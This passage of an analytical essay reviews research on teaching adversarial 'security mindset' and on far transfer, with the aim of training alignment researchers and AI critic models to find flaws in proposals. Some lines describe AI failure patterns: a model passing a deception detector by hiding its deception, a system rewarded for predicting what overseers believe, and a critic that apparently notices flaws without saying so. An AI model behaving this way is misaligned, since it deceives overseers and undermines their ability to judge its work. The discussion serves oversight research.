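The other two students designed their systems as if nobody would cheat. One stored players' progress in a list and dismissed the risk that someone would fill it up, saying no one would be crazy enough to start a million games. Yudkowsky's Mr Topaz reasons similarly about his drones. When the researchers had students describe the task in their own words, only six of the 15 described it as a security problem. These six tended to show more signs of a security mindset during the session, though we can't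 tell whether seeing the task this way helped them or they saw it this way because they were already better at it.

Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of security thinking and didn't judge whether the games became secure. Three students protected their passcodes by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which is very easy to undo. One student guessed that this was "completely useless" by most cryptographic standards. All three had noticed that the passcodes needed protecting, but they didn't know a better way to do it.

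These were volunteers from one university, so the 13 out of 15 result may not hold for other students. But it suggests that a class could do well in an exercise like this at the end of a course without having learnt much from the course.

### A semester of questions about misuse

Young and Krishnamurthi studied a larger group over a longer time, in an accelerated introduction to computer science at Brown University in autumn 2020. The class began with 122 students and ended with 114, and most had little or no security education. With many of the programming assignments, the students also read an article or watched a video about computing and society and wrote a short answer to a question about it.

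The researchers analysed a sample of answers to the seven questions they thought called for adversarial thinking. They recorded whether students experimented with the system, guessed how it worked inside, considered other people's experiences or possible misuse, and referred to earlier homework.

| Task | Answers | Experimented | Guessed how it worked | Considered people or misuse | Referred to earlier homework |
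|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool a plagiarism detector | 25 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Say when combining opinions gives bad results | 25 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Examine how websites handle names | 25 | 11 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Find similar YouTube searches with very different results | 24 | 11 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Find design choices that impose someone else's view | 20 | 0 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Find ways to abuse the class discussion forum | 24 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
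| Name human qualities that user profiles mishandle | 20 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 |

Two people scored the answers, and their agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The scorers applied the rubric in nearly the same way. They agreed on about 97 per cent of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.93, which implies that they would have agreed on about 55 per cent by chance. But they were the course's professor and the teaching assistant in charge of the readings, and they admit that both may have been too generous to their students. A high kappa doesn't rule this out, because it measures only agreement.

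Of the 163 answers, 114 (70 per cent) considered other people's experiences or possible misuse. Some showed the kind of thinking Schneier describes. The discussion forum marked staff with a yellow star, and one student pointed out that anyone could pass as staff by adding a star emoji to their last name. Another noticed that the forum's designers seemed to assume that only students would abuse it. Students tried to fool the plagiarism detector with odd spacing and characters that look like ordinary letters but are encoded differently.

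These students were analysing systems far more complicated than anything they could build. Hamman and Hopkinson had warned that teaching adversarial thinking to people with little technical aptitude might be futile, and these results count against a strong version of that view. But the class did have some aptitude, since about 90 per cent had studied some computing before and all had passed a month-long placement course. They also wrote mostly about social problems, with few technical observations. A student can see that a star emoji is misleading without knowing how the forum works, but many flaws in alignment proposals are visible only to someone who understands how training works.

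The questions also required students to find abuses, biases or ways to fool something, so most answers show what students could find when asked. The column for experiments comes closer to measuring initiative, because when a task required experiments, students got credit only for doing more than it required. For the question about design choices, the researchers thought a good approach was to explore a site as a different kind of user. The instructions didn't suggest this, and none of the 20 sampled groups reported an experiment that earned credit.

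### Did students use what they had already learnt?

Across all seven tasks, six of the 163 answers (about 4 per cent) referred to earlier homework. The counts for the first four tasks were 0, 0, 1 and 1. Young and Krishnamurthi read this as possible evidence that students weren't transferring what they had learnt from one task to the next.

The count is probably too low. The students had little earlier homework to mention in the first task, and the instructions told them to be brief and write no more than three paragraphs. Students can also use an idea without saying where it came from. For example, a student who learns from the plagiarism task that lookalike characters confuse software might try them in a website's name field a week later and report only the result.

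Many more students tried unusual characters in the name task than in the plagiarism task, even though Young and Krishnamurthi would expect such characters to be more common in prose than in names. They think the readings, class discussion and feedback may have contributed to the difference, but they don't claim to know the cause. Students could also have got the idea from the article they had just read for the name task, which lists false beliefs that programmers have about names.

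By the last task the answers had become shallower, and students complained in course evaluations that the work felt repetitive. Young and Krishnamurthi suggest that this could itself be a sign of transfer, if students had recognised the same issues and didn't want to repeat themselves. That reading is generous, since students did the last task at the end of a semester of online classes during a pandemic. The decline is still a useful warning for anyone who takes tsvibt's advice to play the builder–breaker game five or ten times as much, because people who keep finding the same kind of flaw may stop looking carefully.

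The researchers would most like to know what these students will do later, such as whether one who helps build a face-recognition system will notice the harm it could do, test it on a diverse group of people, and speak up. The study can't show this, because the researchers followed the class only through the semester and gave the students a question every time.

### Do people who build systems find more flaws?

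Yudkowsky thinks designing a system to need fewer assumptions takes a deeper skill than inventing attacks. *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, by Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, has data relevant to this claim because all 75 students in the study both defended a program and attacked other people's. They were final-year undergraduates and graduate students in a security class at New York University in autumn 2013.

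In the first week, each student wrote a program that lets users read, overwrite or add to a file only if they have permission. In the second, the students received copies of one another's programs and wrote attacks on them. Sixty-one of the programs worked well enough to test, and 68 students produced 325 valid attacks between them. The researchers ran every attack against each of the 61 programs, for a total of 19,825 trials.

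A student's attack score was the percentage of defences that at least one of their attacks broke. Scores ranged from 23 to 92 per cent. Students who submitted more attacks tended to do better, but most got nearly all of their score from a single attack.

The powerful attacks targeted a type of mistake that many defenders were likely to make. Some students had assumed that only one file would be open at a time, so they stored one set of permissions for the whole program instead of one for each file. An attacker could open two files and use the permissions for one to access the other. A single attack exploiting this assumption could defeat many programs whose code was otherwise quite different. Demski wants breakers to look for this kind of broad counterexample.

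Students who wrote good defences also wrote good attacks, but many good attackers had written poor defences. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the deeper skill requires more than the ability to invent attacks. But the defence may have been the harder programming exercise, because a defender has to get everything right while an attacker has to find only one mistake. Good programmers would then do well at both, and average ones might manage only the attacks.

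Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that teachers may do more good by emphasising defence, though they say their data don't establish cause and effect. Every student wrote a defence first, so nobody attacked without having built something. Hooshangi and colleagues also found that students who could break their own programs had usually written poor ones. This is partly inevitable, since a perfect program can't be broken, and it is no reason to discourage people from attacking their own work.

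### The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests

A series of contests allows a rough comparison between people who had built a system and people who hadn't. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, analysed three contests from 2015 with a total of 116 teams. Each contest had three stages of about two weeks:

1. Teams build a program to a specification that includes security goals.
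2. Teams read one another's code and submit test cases that make it fail.
3. Builders repair their programs. If one repair fixes several failures, these count as a single fault.

A fault that breaks a security goal is worth four times as many points as an ordinary one. Teams that find the same fault share the points for it, so a team scores more for faults that others miss.

One contest involved a cash machine and a bank that communicate over a network, with an attacker in between. The builders of one submission encrypted the machine's messages but overlooked the need to make each one unique. The attacker couldn't read a withdrawal message but could record it and send it again, and the bank would then take the money out of the account twice.

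Another team sent its messages through a widely used security library, so the other teams could break its program only by finding a flaw in the library. The team still had to assume that the library was secure, but many more people had checked that assumption than would ever check the team's own code. Coral gives similar advice about passwords. She would rather rely on a well-studied hash function than on newly written code for hiding them.

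The contest organisers used software to check breakers' claims. It ran nearly every test case on both the target and a reference version of the program, and accepted the test case only if the target failed and the reference version didn't. In the spring contest, it rejected 15,314 of 24,796 submissions, or 62 per cent. Most of these contestants were experienced programmers who had just completed courses on software security and cryptography. Alignment researchers have no reference version to check an objection against, so they could raise as many false alarms without finding out.

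Of the 108 teams that took part in breaking, 93 had also built a program good enough to qualify. After adjusting for team size and contest, these 93 teams found about 5.4 more security faults each than the other 15 (p = 0.012). The standard error was about 2.1, so the plausible range is roughly one to ten extra faults. The qualifying builders' overall breaking score, which includes ordinary mistakes, was also higher on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.127).

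Building may have helped, but the organisers didn't choose at random who would build. Of the 15 teams that hadn't qualified, 12 had tried to build something and failed. As Ruef and colleagues point out, these teams may just have been weaker programmers. The successful builders had also spent two weeks on the same problem that the other programs were meant to solve, so they knew its difficult parts. This knowledge would help them break another team's bank, but it might not help with a different kind of program.

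The result slightly supports attempting an alignment problem before criticising other people's solutions to it. tsvibt recommends the opposite order. Anyone running a workshop could try both.

According to Jensen and colleagues, later research has mostly classified the mistakes and weaknesses in contestants' programs, and little is known about how taking part affects what students learn. Several security courses use the contest as an assignment anyway.

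### Teaching students to predict an opponent

Hamman and Hopkinson were more hopeful about teaching strategic reasoning than unconventional thinking. In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues tested security students before and after lessons on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Hamman (2016) reports in *Improving the Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Behavioral Game Theory* that the lessons significantly improved the students' strategic reasoning. This is the most direct evidence here that teaching can change some part of adversarial thinking. But "significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the improvement could still be small.

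The skill is also some way from finding new flaws, as a simple example shows. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors, and a thief who picks the unwatched one gets £3 million behind door A or £1 million behind door B. A guard who always watches door A will lose £1 million to a thief who works this out. The guard does better by choosing at random, watching door A with a probability q that makes the two doors equally attractive:

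3(1 − q) = 1 × q, so q = 3/4

The thief can then expect only £750,000 from either door. A student who has learnt to reason like this will be better at predicting which door a thief will choose, but won't necessarily notice that the thief could come in through a window.

*Improving Cybersecurity Education* (Hamman, Markham and colleagues, 2015) suggests why noticing the window may be harder to teach. It reports interviews with 30 students from one class, conducted as part of the larger project. The students were generally uncomfortable with open-ended questions and preferred to know a question's limits before answering. They also didn't think of themselves as people who take risks or work outside the expected limits. The interviewers didn't test whether such students find fewer flaws, but someone who wants to know the limits of a problem first will probably find it hard to decide for themselves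 what the problem is.

Universities also have reasons to teach the parts of adversarial thinking that are easier to define. Georgia Southern's *Adversarial Thinking*, a set of slides on why and how to teach the subject, notes that it meets a requirement for official recognition as a centre of excellence. Students must be able to identify different kinds of attackers and compare their resources, methods, motives and willingness to take risks. A teacher can teach and test this, but a student could pass by learning a list of attackers, much as someone can learn a list of alignment failures without being able to add to it.

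### What a contest could test

Only one of these studies compared scores before and after teaching, and participants in all of them knew at least roughly what to look for.

| Study | What participants were looking for | Comparison | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Ways to stop players cheating | No control group | In one session |
| Young and Krishnamurthi | Mostly harms, biases and misuse | No control group | Seven times in a semester, without tracking individuals |
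| Hooshangi and colleagues | Ways past classmates' defences | Attack and defence scores in one class, with no control group | In two assignments, with no follow-up |
| Ruef and colleagues | Faults in other teams' programs | Teams that had or hadn't qualified as builders, not randomly assigned | During the contest, with no follow-up |
| Hamman's experiment | Other people's strategic choices | Students' earlier scores | Before and after the lessons |

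The contests could provide a much better test with little extra work, because they already attract dozens of teams and score most faults automatically. The organisers could randomly assign half the teams to build the program and have the others spend the same two weeks studying known attacks. All the teams would then try to break the same set of programs.

The published results give a rough idea of how many teams this would take. The standard error of 2.1 for a comparison of 93 teams with 15 implies that the number of security faults a team found had a standard deviation of about

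2.1 / √(1/93 + 1/15) ≈ 7.6

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 faults at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (7.6 / 5.4)² ≈ 31 teams

That makes 62 teams, and 65 took part in the breaking stage of the spring 2015 contest alone. If the true advantage is only half as large, the organisers would need about four times as many teams, which would mean combining several contests. They could also add a third group that builds a different program. If those teams did as well as the teams that built the program under attack, building would seem to teach something more general than where one problem's difficult parts are.

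## Does a habit of finding flaws carry over from one field to another?

Psychologists call it transfer when someone uses what they learnt on one task to do a different one. Transfer is near if the tasks are similar, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car with a similar engine to the old one. It is far if the tasks seem to have little in common. People who recommend security mindset to alignment researchers hope for far transfer, because they expect practice with passwords and drones to help someone find flaws in a plan for training an AI system.

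"Near" and "far" are vague, though. In *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argue that researchers had made little progress in a century on whether far transfer happens, because they kept comparing studies that were far in different ways. The table below lists the nine dimensions of transfer they describe. The first three concern what a person learnt, and the other six concern when and where the person uses it.

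The table compares two people on these dimensions. One breaks password systems in a university course and reviews an alignment proposal at work a year later. The other plays the ELK game at a weekend workshop and reads a different kind of alignment proposal a month later.

| Dimension | From passwords to alignment | From ELK to another alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Type of skill | A general habit of questioning assumptions | Partly a specific trick, such as looking for a human simulator |
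| Change in performance | Raising an objection they would have missed | The same |
| Demands on memory | Nobody mentions the course | Nobody mentions the workshop |
| Subject | Very different | Fairly similar |
| Place | Classroom to office | Workshop to office |
| Time | A year | A month |
| Purpose | Coursework to paid work | Practice to real research |
| Company | Classmates to alone | A partner to alone |
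| Form | Working code to a written plan | Conversation to a written plan |

The ELK player's new problem is near in subject but not especially near in any other respect. The memory row matters most here because it covers the difference between finding flaws when asked and finding them unprompted. A well-known series of experiments measured a similar difference using a problem about a tumour.

### The doctor and the general

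Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students to imagine a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weaker ray would harm neither. The doctor can solve the problem by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour and are strong only there.

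Few people think of this on their own. But some of the students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general needs his whole army, so he divides it into small groups and sends each down a different road, timing them to arrive together.

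In one experiment, 143 students worked from booklets. Those given a story could look back at it and knew it might contain a hint. Of the students without a story, 8 per cent found the doctor's solution or part of it, compared with 76 per cent of those with the fortress story. A third group read about a general who splits his army for the same march, but to put on an impressive parade. That story has the same solution but a different problem, and 49 per cent of its readers found the doctor's solution.

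In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave the hint to only some people. They had 27 people memorise three stories, the second of which was the fortress story, for what looked like a test of recall. A few minutes later, everyone tried the tumour problem. Twelve people were told that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them (92 per cent) solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three (20 per cent) found at least part of the solution. Two of those three found only part of it and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one person noticed the connection.

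Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 pieces of information, and everyone remembered that the roads spread out like the spokes of a wheel. So the people without a hint knew what they needed and could almost certainly have used it, but they didn't think to.

In a further experiment, people memorised only the fortress story, and 41 per cent solved the problem without a hint. Others tried the problem first, then memorised the story and tried again. Only 35 per cent found the solution on the second attempt, although already having an unsolved problem in mind should have made the connection easier to see. Taking a break from the problem didn't explain their success, because none of the ten people who memorised an irrelevant story solved it afterwards.

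Holyoak and Koh (1987) summarise typical results in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*. About 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, 30 per cent with a story but no hint, and 75 per cent with both. On these figures, the story can help about 65 people in every 100, but only 20 of them benefit without being told to use it. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in a Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and again found that people with a hint did significantly better.

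This is the best measurement here of the gap between having an idea and thinking to use it, but it probably understates the gap for someone reviewing an alignment proposal. The people without a hint still knew they had a problem to solve, while the engineer in the first section, asked only to estimate computing costs, doesn't know there is one. The people in the experiments also had to find solutions, rather than a flaw in a plan that looked finished.

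### What comparing two stories adds

If people rarely connect one story to a new problem, perhaps they need to learn the general idea behind the story. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried to get students to extract this idea from a single story, for example by stating the principle for them, but this didn't help much.

Reading two similar stories helped more than reading one. Some students read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once, then wrote down how the stories were alike. More of them solved the tumour problem, both before and after a hint, than students who had read one of these stories and an unrelated one. Those who better described what the stories had in common were also more likely to solve it.

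The students might have benefited just from reading two examples, without comparing them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested this by asking only some students to compare the two stories. Before the hint that the stories were relevant, 47 per cent of those who compared them solved the tumour problem, against 16 per cent of those who only read and summarised them. After the hint, the totals were 68 and 74 per cent. Comparing the stories seems to have helped students notice that they were relevant, but not to use them once told.

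That result is less encouraging than it looks for anyone who wants to train unprompted problem-finding, because the benefit didn't last. The students had met the tumour problem immediately after the stories, in the same session. In the next experiment, students first spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study, and only 11 per cent of those who had compared the stories then solved the problem without a hint, about as many as one would expect with no story at all. After a week, it was 7 per cent.

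Catrambone and Holyoak point out that, without a hint, the week's delay lowered performance only a little further. They concluded that the main obstacle was the change of setting, which encouraged people to treat the new problem as unrelated to the old stories. With a hint, 71 per cent could solve it after half an hour and 47 per cent after a week, so forgetting did have some effect.

The researchers eventually found a combination that worked. In the last experiment, 23 students studied three cases. The third involved an aquarium, and about half the students had to solve it themselves. The students also answered pointed questions about the cases, such as why it mattered that the soldiers all arrived together. This improved on asking how the stories were similar, which people had tended to answer with things like "a hero saves the day". The researchers also reworded the tumour problem to mention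 rays reaching the tumour "all at once", which echoes the stories.

A week later, after an unrelated task, 74 per cent of the students solved the tumour problem without a hint.

| What students did before the tumour problem | Solved it without a hint | Solved it in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Read two stories, then took the test | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two stories, then took the test | 47% | 68% |
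| Compared two stories, then took the test a week later | 7% | 47% |
| Studied three cases with pointed questions, then took the reworded test a week later | 74% | 91% |

With only 23 students, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 87 per cent, but even the lower end is far above 7 per cent. It's less clear which change caused the improvement. The rewording helped, at least in combination with the other changes. In an earlier experiment with a shorter delay, among students who had the pointed questions and the extra problem, 53 per cent solved the reworded version and 18 per cent solved the original. Trainers can choose better cases and questions, but they have no control over how the next flawed proposal will be worded.

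Solving the third case may have helped a little more than reading it (83 against 64 per cent), but with groups of 12 and 11 the difference could easily be chance. So the experiment doesn't show whether readers of the ELK report should stop and look for each counterexample themselves, as seemed sensible earlier.

Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) found the same benefit with a more practical skill, negotiation. In *Learning and Transfer*, they taught negotiation strategies to beginners, who learnt much more from comparing two cases than from studying the same two separately. More help with the comparison made the beginners more likely to use what they had learnt. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) later called comparison during learning the best-established way to get people to transfer an idea between situations that share only an underlying structure.

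Comparing problems at the time of the test can also help. In *Converging on a new role for analogy in problem solving and retrieval*, Kurtz and Loewenstein found that comparing two unsolved problems that needed the same solution made people more likely to remember the one example they had studied earlier. Even a reviewer with ordinary training could try this by putting two alignment proposals side by side and asking what both depend on.

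### When the new problem looks familiar

A change of setting matters much less if the new problem resembles the old one on the surface. A participant in Gick and Holyoak's 1980 study mentioned an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs. A strong laser could mend the broken filament but would shatter the glass, so the repairers used several weak lasers from different angles. Holyoak and Koh turned this into a problem and gave it to psychology students whose textbook had explained the tumour problem.

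The 21 students had discussed the tumour problem in class three to seven days earlier, and nobody told them it was relevant. Even so, 17 of them found the solution to the light bulb problem, compared with one of the ten students whose textbook didn't mention the tumour problem. Three of the four who failed couldn't solve the tumour problem either, so they had probably never learnt its solution.

Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature two situations share makes the earlier one a little easier to remember, even if the feature is irrelevant to the solution. Lasers have more in common with X-rays than armies do, so a story about lasers should come to mind more easily during a problem about X-rays than a story about armies would. In their second experiment, both superficial and structural similarities affected whether people thought of the earlier case, but structural ones mattered more once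 people knew it was relevant.

Someone who has played the ELK game will probably spot a human simulator in another proposal about cameras and reporters. They may well miss one in a plan to train an AI system to summarise medical research by rewarding the summaries that doctors find most accurate. The problem has the same structure, because the system can do well by predicting what the doctors will believe, but the plan has no vault to remind the player of the game.

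### Chess, music and memory training

The experiments with stories lasted an hour or two at most. People have spent much longer learning chess or music, or practising memory exercises on a computer, often hoping to become better at thinking in general. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of such programmes in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. After accounting for how well the studies were designed, they found that the training had no appreciable effect on skills unlike those trained.

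A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group spends the same time as the trained group on another activity, so that both groups get attention from the researchers and have some reason to expect improvement. If children who learn chess do better at mathematics than a passive control group, the cause may be the chess or the extra attention. In meta-analyses of chess, music and memory training, the benefits were small to moderate overall and tended to be smaller in better-designed studies.

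*Working memory training in typically developing children*, which combines 393 results from 2,375 children who practised holding information in mind while using it, shows the pattern most clearly. The children got better at memory tasks, improving more on tasks that were more like the training. Their intelligence, mathematics and language hardly changed, especially in studies with an active control group. Earlier estimates put children's gains at about 0.46 standard deviations for memory tasks, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, and 0.12 for other abilities, enough to reach only about the 55th.

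The conclusion is disputed for music lessons. *Near and far transfer*, a reply to the claim that music lessons have no effect on other abilities, reanalyses the data behind that claim. It argues that the original analysis left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. The corrected analysis found a significant effect. Researchers also disagree about the control groups, because direct comparisons of active and passive groups have found little difference in performance.

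Detterman (1993) made the sceptical case before these meta-analyses, arguing that people hardly ever transfer what they learn to new situations. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes others who think transfer is everywhere if one knows where to look, and some who want to give up the concept. Barnett and Ceci think it's a mistake to look for a single figure for far transfer, because that figure would average over studies that differ on all nine dimensions.

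I think the chess and memory results mainly count against the hope that breaking things makes people generally sharper or more suspicious. They are less relevant to a course that teaches particular ideas, such as that a search finds rare failures. Unlike a memory exercise, which contains no idea that a child could apply to fractions, the builder–breaker game contains several that a researcher could apply to another proposal, though the harder part is probably remembering to apply them.

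### Teaching people to reason

Courses in critical thinking are a closer comparison because they teach ideas that apply to many subjects. In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results from studies of such teaching and found an average improvement of about 0.30 standard deviations on standardised tests of critical thinking. This would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Students gained more from teaching that included discussion, realistic problems and mentoring.

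The improvement is modest but worth having, and builder–breaker workshops can easily include discussion and realistic problems. However, students taking a standardised test of critical thinking are typically given an argument and must say what is wrong with it or what follows from it. They know they are supposed to be critical, so the tests measure how well they recognise and find flaws when told to look.

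Training against particular biases has produced larger effects. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in 2015 in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about several common biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The game explained the biases and gave people practice and feedback. It reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months later. The video reduced it by about 19 per cent at both times.

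It's encouraging that so much of the effect lasted two months after a single session. But the tests were questionnaires about the same biases the training covered, so this is fairly near transfer. People could also have recognised what the questions were testing.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to remove that cue in a 2019 study of 290 graduate students on professional courses. All the students received training against confirmation bias, and as part of their ordinary studies they all solved a business case about whether a racing team should compete on a cold day after a series of engine failures. Nobody told them the case was related to bias. Because of how the sessions happened to be scheduled, some students solved the case before the training and others after it.

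The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened a seal. If students look only at the races in which the engine failed, temperature doesn't seem to matter. To see that it does, they have to think to ask about the races without failures, nearly all of which took place in warm weather. The trained students were less likely to choose to race. The journal later published a correction to the paper, so any quoted effect size should come from the corrected version.

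Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people find a flaw unprompted. The students had to notice that a plausible argument relied on incomplete data, in a different subject from the training and without a reminder. The study's main weakness is that the timetable determined who had the training first, not random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The students also knew that they were expected to think hard about a business case. And the case required them to look for evidence against the obvious answer, which is exactly what they had been taught to do, so the result doesn't show that they would notice other kinds of flaw.

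### What this predicts for alignment exercises

None of these experiments involved alignment, so their lessons for it are inferences. The most direct is that repeated play on one problem prepares people poorly for others. Someone who plays 20 rounds of ELK sees 20 counterexamples with the same vault and the same two reporters, and will tend to remember them when another problem involves a vault. Variety alone may not be enough, since Young and Krishnamurthi's students had varied cases but rarely referred to earlier homework. The published account describes no exercise in which the students compared the cases systematically.

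A workshop could instead choose three failures with the same structure from very different subjects. One might be the deception detector, which a model can satisfy by being honest or by hiding its deception. Another might be the human simulator. The third could be a hospital that gets bonuses for short waits in its emergency department, measured from when patients come through the door, and so leaves some of them outside in ambulances. Participants would then answer pointed questions about all three:

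1. What did the people in charge reward?
2. What else could earn the same reward?
3. Why couldn't they tell the difference?

Participants asked only what the cases have in common would probably give too many answers like "somebody cheated". Each case could happen without anyone intending to cheat, and a participant who looks for cheating will miss the next case that involves none.

A test of whether the habit carries over should come at least a week after the training, from a different person and as part of some other task. Catrambone and Holyoak's students seemed to have learnt to notice the connection, but no longer did after half an hour of unrelated questions. A workshop that tests people on its last afternoon, in the same room and with the same instructor, could get an equally impressive result that disappears by the next day.

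Learning a pattern can also reduce the number of other ideas people come up with. In the 1980 experiment with booklets, students who had read the fortress story came up with an average of 1.2 other ideas for treating the tumour, compared with 2.1 among those with no story. Only 2 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 per cent of those with no story. They may have felt less need for other ideas because they already had a good one, but a breaker who has just found a human simulator is in the same position and could miss a second, worse flaw in the proposal.

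People also apply patterns where they don't fit. Some of Gick and Holyoak's students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of these, 80 per cent suggested cutting a path to the tumour, compared with 43 per cent of the other students, although the problem ruled out an operation. In alignment, the equivalent mistake is a false alarm of the kind lc complains about, so the training should include a few proposals that resemble the failed ones but have a feature that blocks the usual objection.

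Giving people the hint every time may be easier than training them to notice connections. A laboratory could require reviewers to go through a list of known counterexamples and ask whether each one applies to the proposal. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, the hint raised the success rate from 20 to 92 per cent, a bigger improvement than most of the training produced. But participants had only three stories to check, and Gick and Holyoak doubted that anyone could search everything they know in this way. Reviewers could probably manage a list of ten general patterns, but not one of several hundred specific counterexamples. They would also use the list only when someone had asked for a review, so it would not help the engineer who was asked about computing costs.

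All these studies tested whether people would think to use something they had already learnt, such as the story of the general or the habit of looking for missing evidence. Yudkowsky wants people who notice dangers that nobody has described, and there may be no earlier case to remember for some of them. A workshop could test whether its training helps with such dangers by leaving one type of counterexample out of the exercises, then including a proposal with that flaw in the delayed test. If trained participants beat the others only on the types they had studied, they would have learnt a useful set of objections but not how to find new ones.

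## Can AI critics take over the search for flaws, or help people learn it?

A laboratory could give the breaker's job to a language model, or have its researchers practise against one. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI tested an early AI critic on a task much easier than criticising an alignment proposal.

### Criticising summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries. One summary, for example, said that a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in a video game.

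They then asked paid reviewers to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Reviewers who could see up to eight criticisms from the model found about 50 per cent more than those who worked alone. Because a longer list could simply contain more mistaken criticisms, the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with help (each with a standard error of about five points). The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both conditions (73 per cent alone and 71 per cent with help).

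These reviewers knew they should look for flaws. Those who had help from the model seem to have searched less themselves. They took about as many criticisms from the model as unaided reviewers found in total, and wrote roughly half that many on their own.

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model can say what is wrong with an answer whenever it can tell that something is. They compared three abilities, using pairs of answers that the model had written to the same question:

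1. To measure how well it produces answers, they took one at random.
2. To measure how well it recognises flawed answers, they had it choose the one it considered less likely to contain a flaw.
3. To measure how well it states flaws, they had it criticise both answers. People judged how serious each criticism was, and the answer with the less serious one won.

On summaries, the model chose better answers using its own judgement than people did using its criticisms. Larger models were better critics, but this gap stayed about the same. The model may therefore have detected problems that it didn't put into words, which is the same worry as in ELK. Or it may have learnt that a certain writing style often goes with bad summaries, without identifying what was wrong with any particular one. On sums and reading-comprehension questions, people using the criticisms chose better answers than the model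 did.

### Real bugs and invented ones

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. They paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, so the researchers knew what a critic ought to find. The programmers also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least some of the time.

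In one case, a program was supposed to open only files in a folder called /safedir, so it checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder called /safedir-private would also pass. Schneier's examples depend on the same kind of false assumption.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But they didn't always know the software involved, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models.

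The models also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and more trivial ones. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also to raise false alarms. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed 24 per cent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated answers from the same group without the critic, they gave a rating that low only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had objected to. It found real problems that the first reviewer had missed, but about three in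 four of its objections were wrong or made little difference to the rating.

### What if nobody announces a flaw?

Newer tests use research proposals, which are closer to alignment proposals than summaries or short programs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a language model introduce one methodological flaw into each, typically changing only 2 per cent of the text. The model under test then had to choose the sounder design from the original and the altered version, and scored a point only if it chose correctly with the two shown in both orders.

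Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 per cent on the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This probably understates its ability a little, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy. They also estimated that only about 86 per cent of the remaining pairs were valid, so even a perfect judge might lose points.

In one pair, the flawed design left out certain failures when calculating a method's win rate. A model called this a red flag when it read the original design first, but praised the same choice when it read the flawed design first. Models also tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more detailed, more open about its weakness or closer to common practice. A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake, because a plan that specifies everything looks well thought out.

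Asking a model to choose between two designs tells it that one is worse. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, removed that clue by showing models a single proposal and asking whether it was sound. They used 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, and classed 42 per cent as weak and the rest as sound, based on reviewers' scores. The table gives averages for 12 models under two instructions. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

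| Instruction | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that were weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the proposal | 74.0% | 91.8% | 37% |
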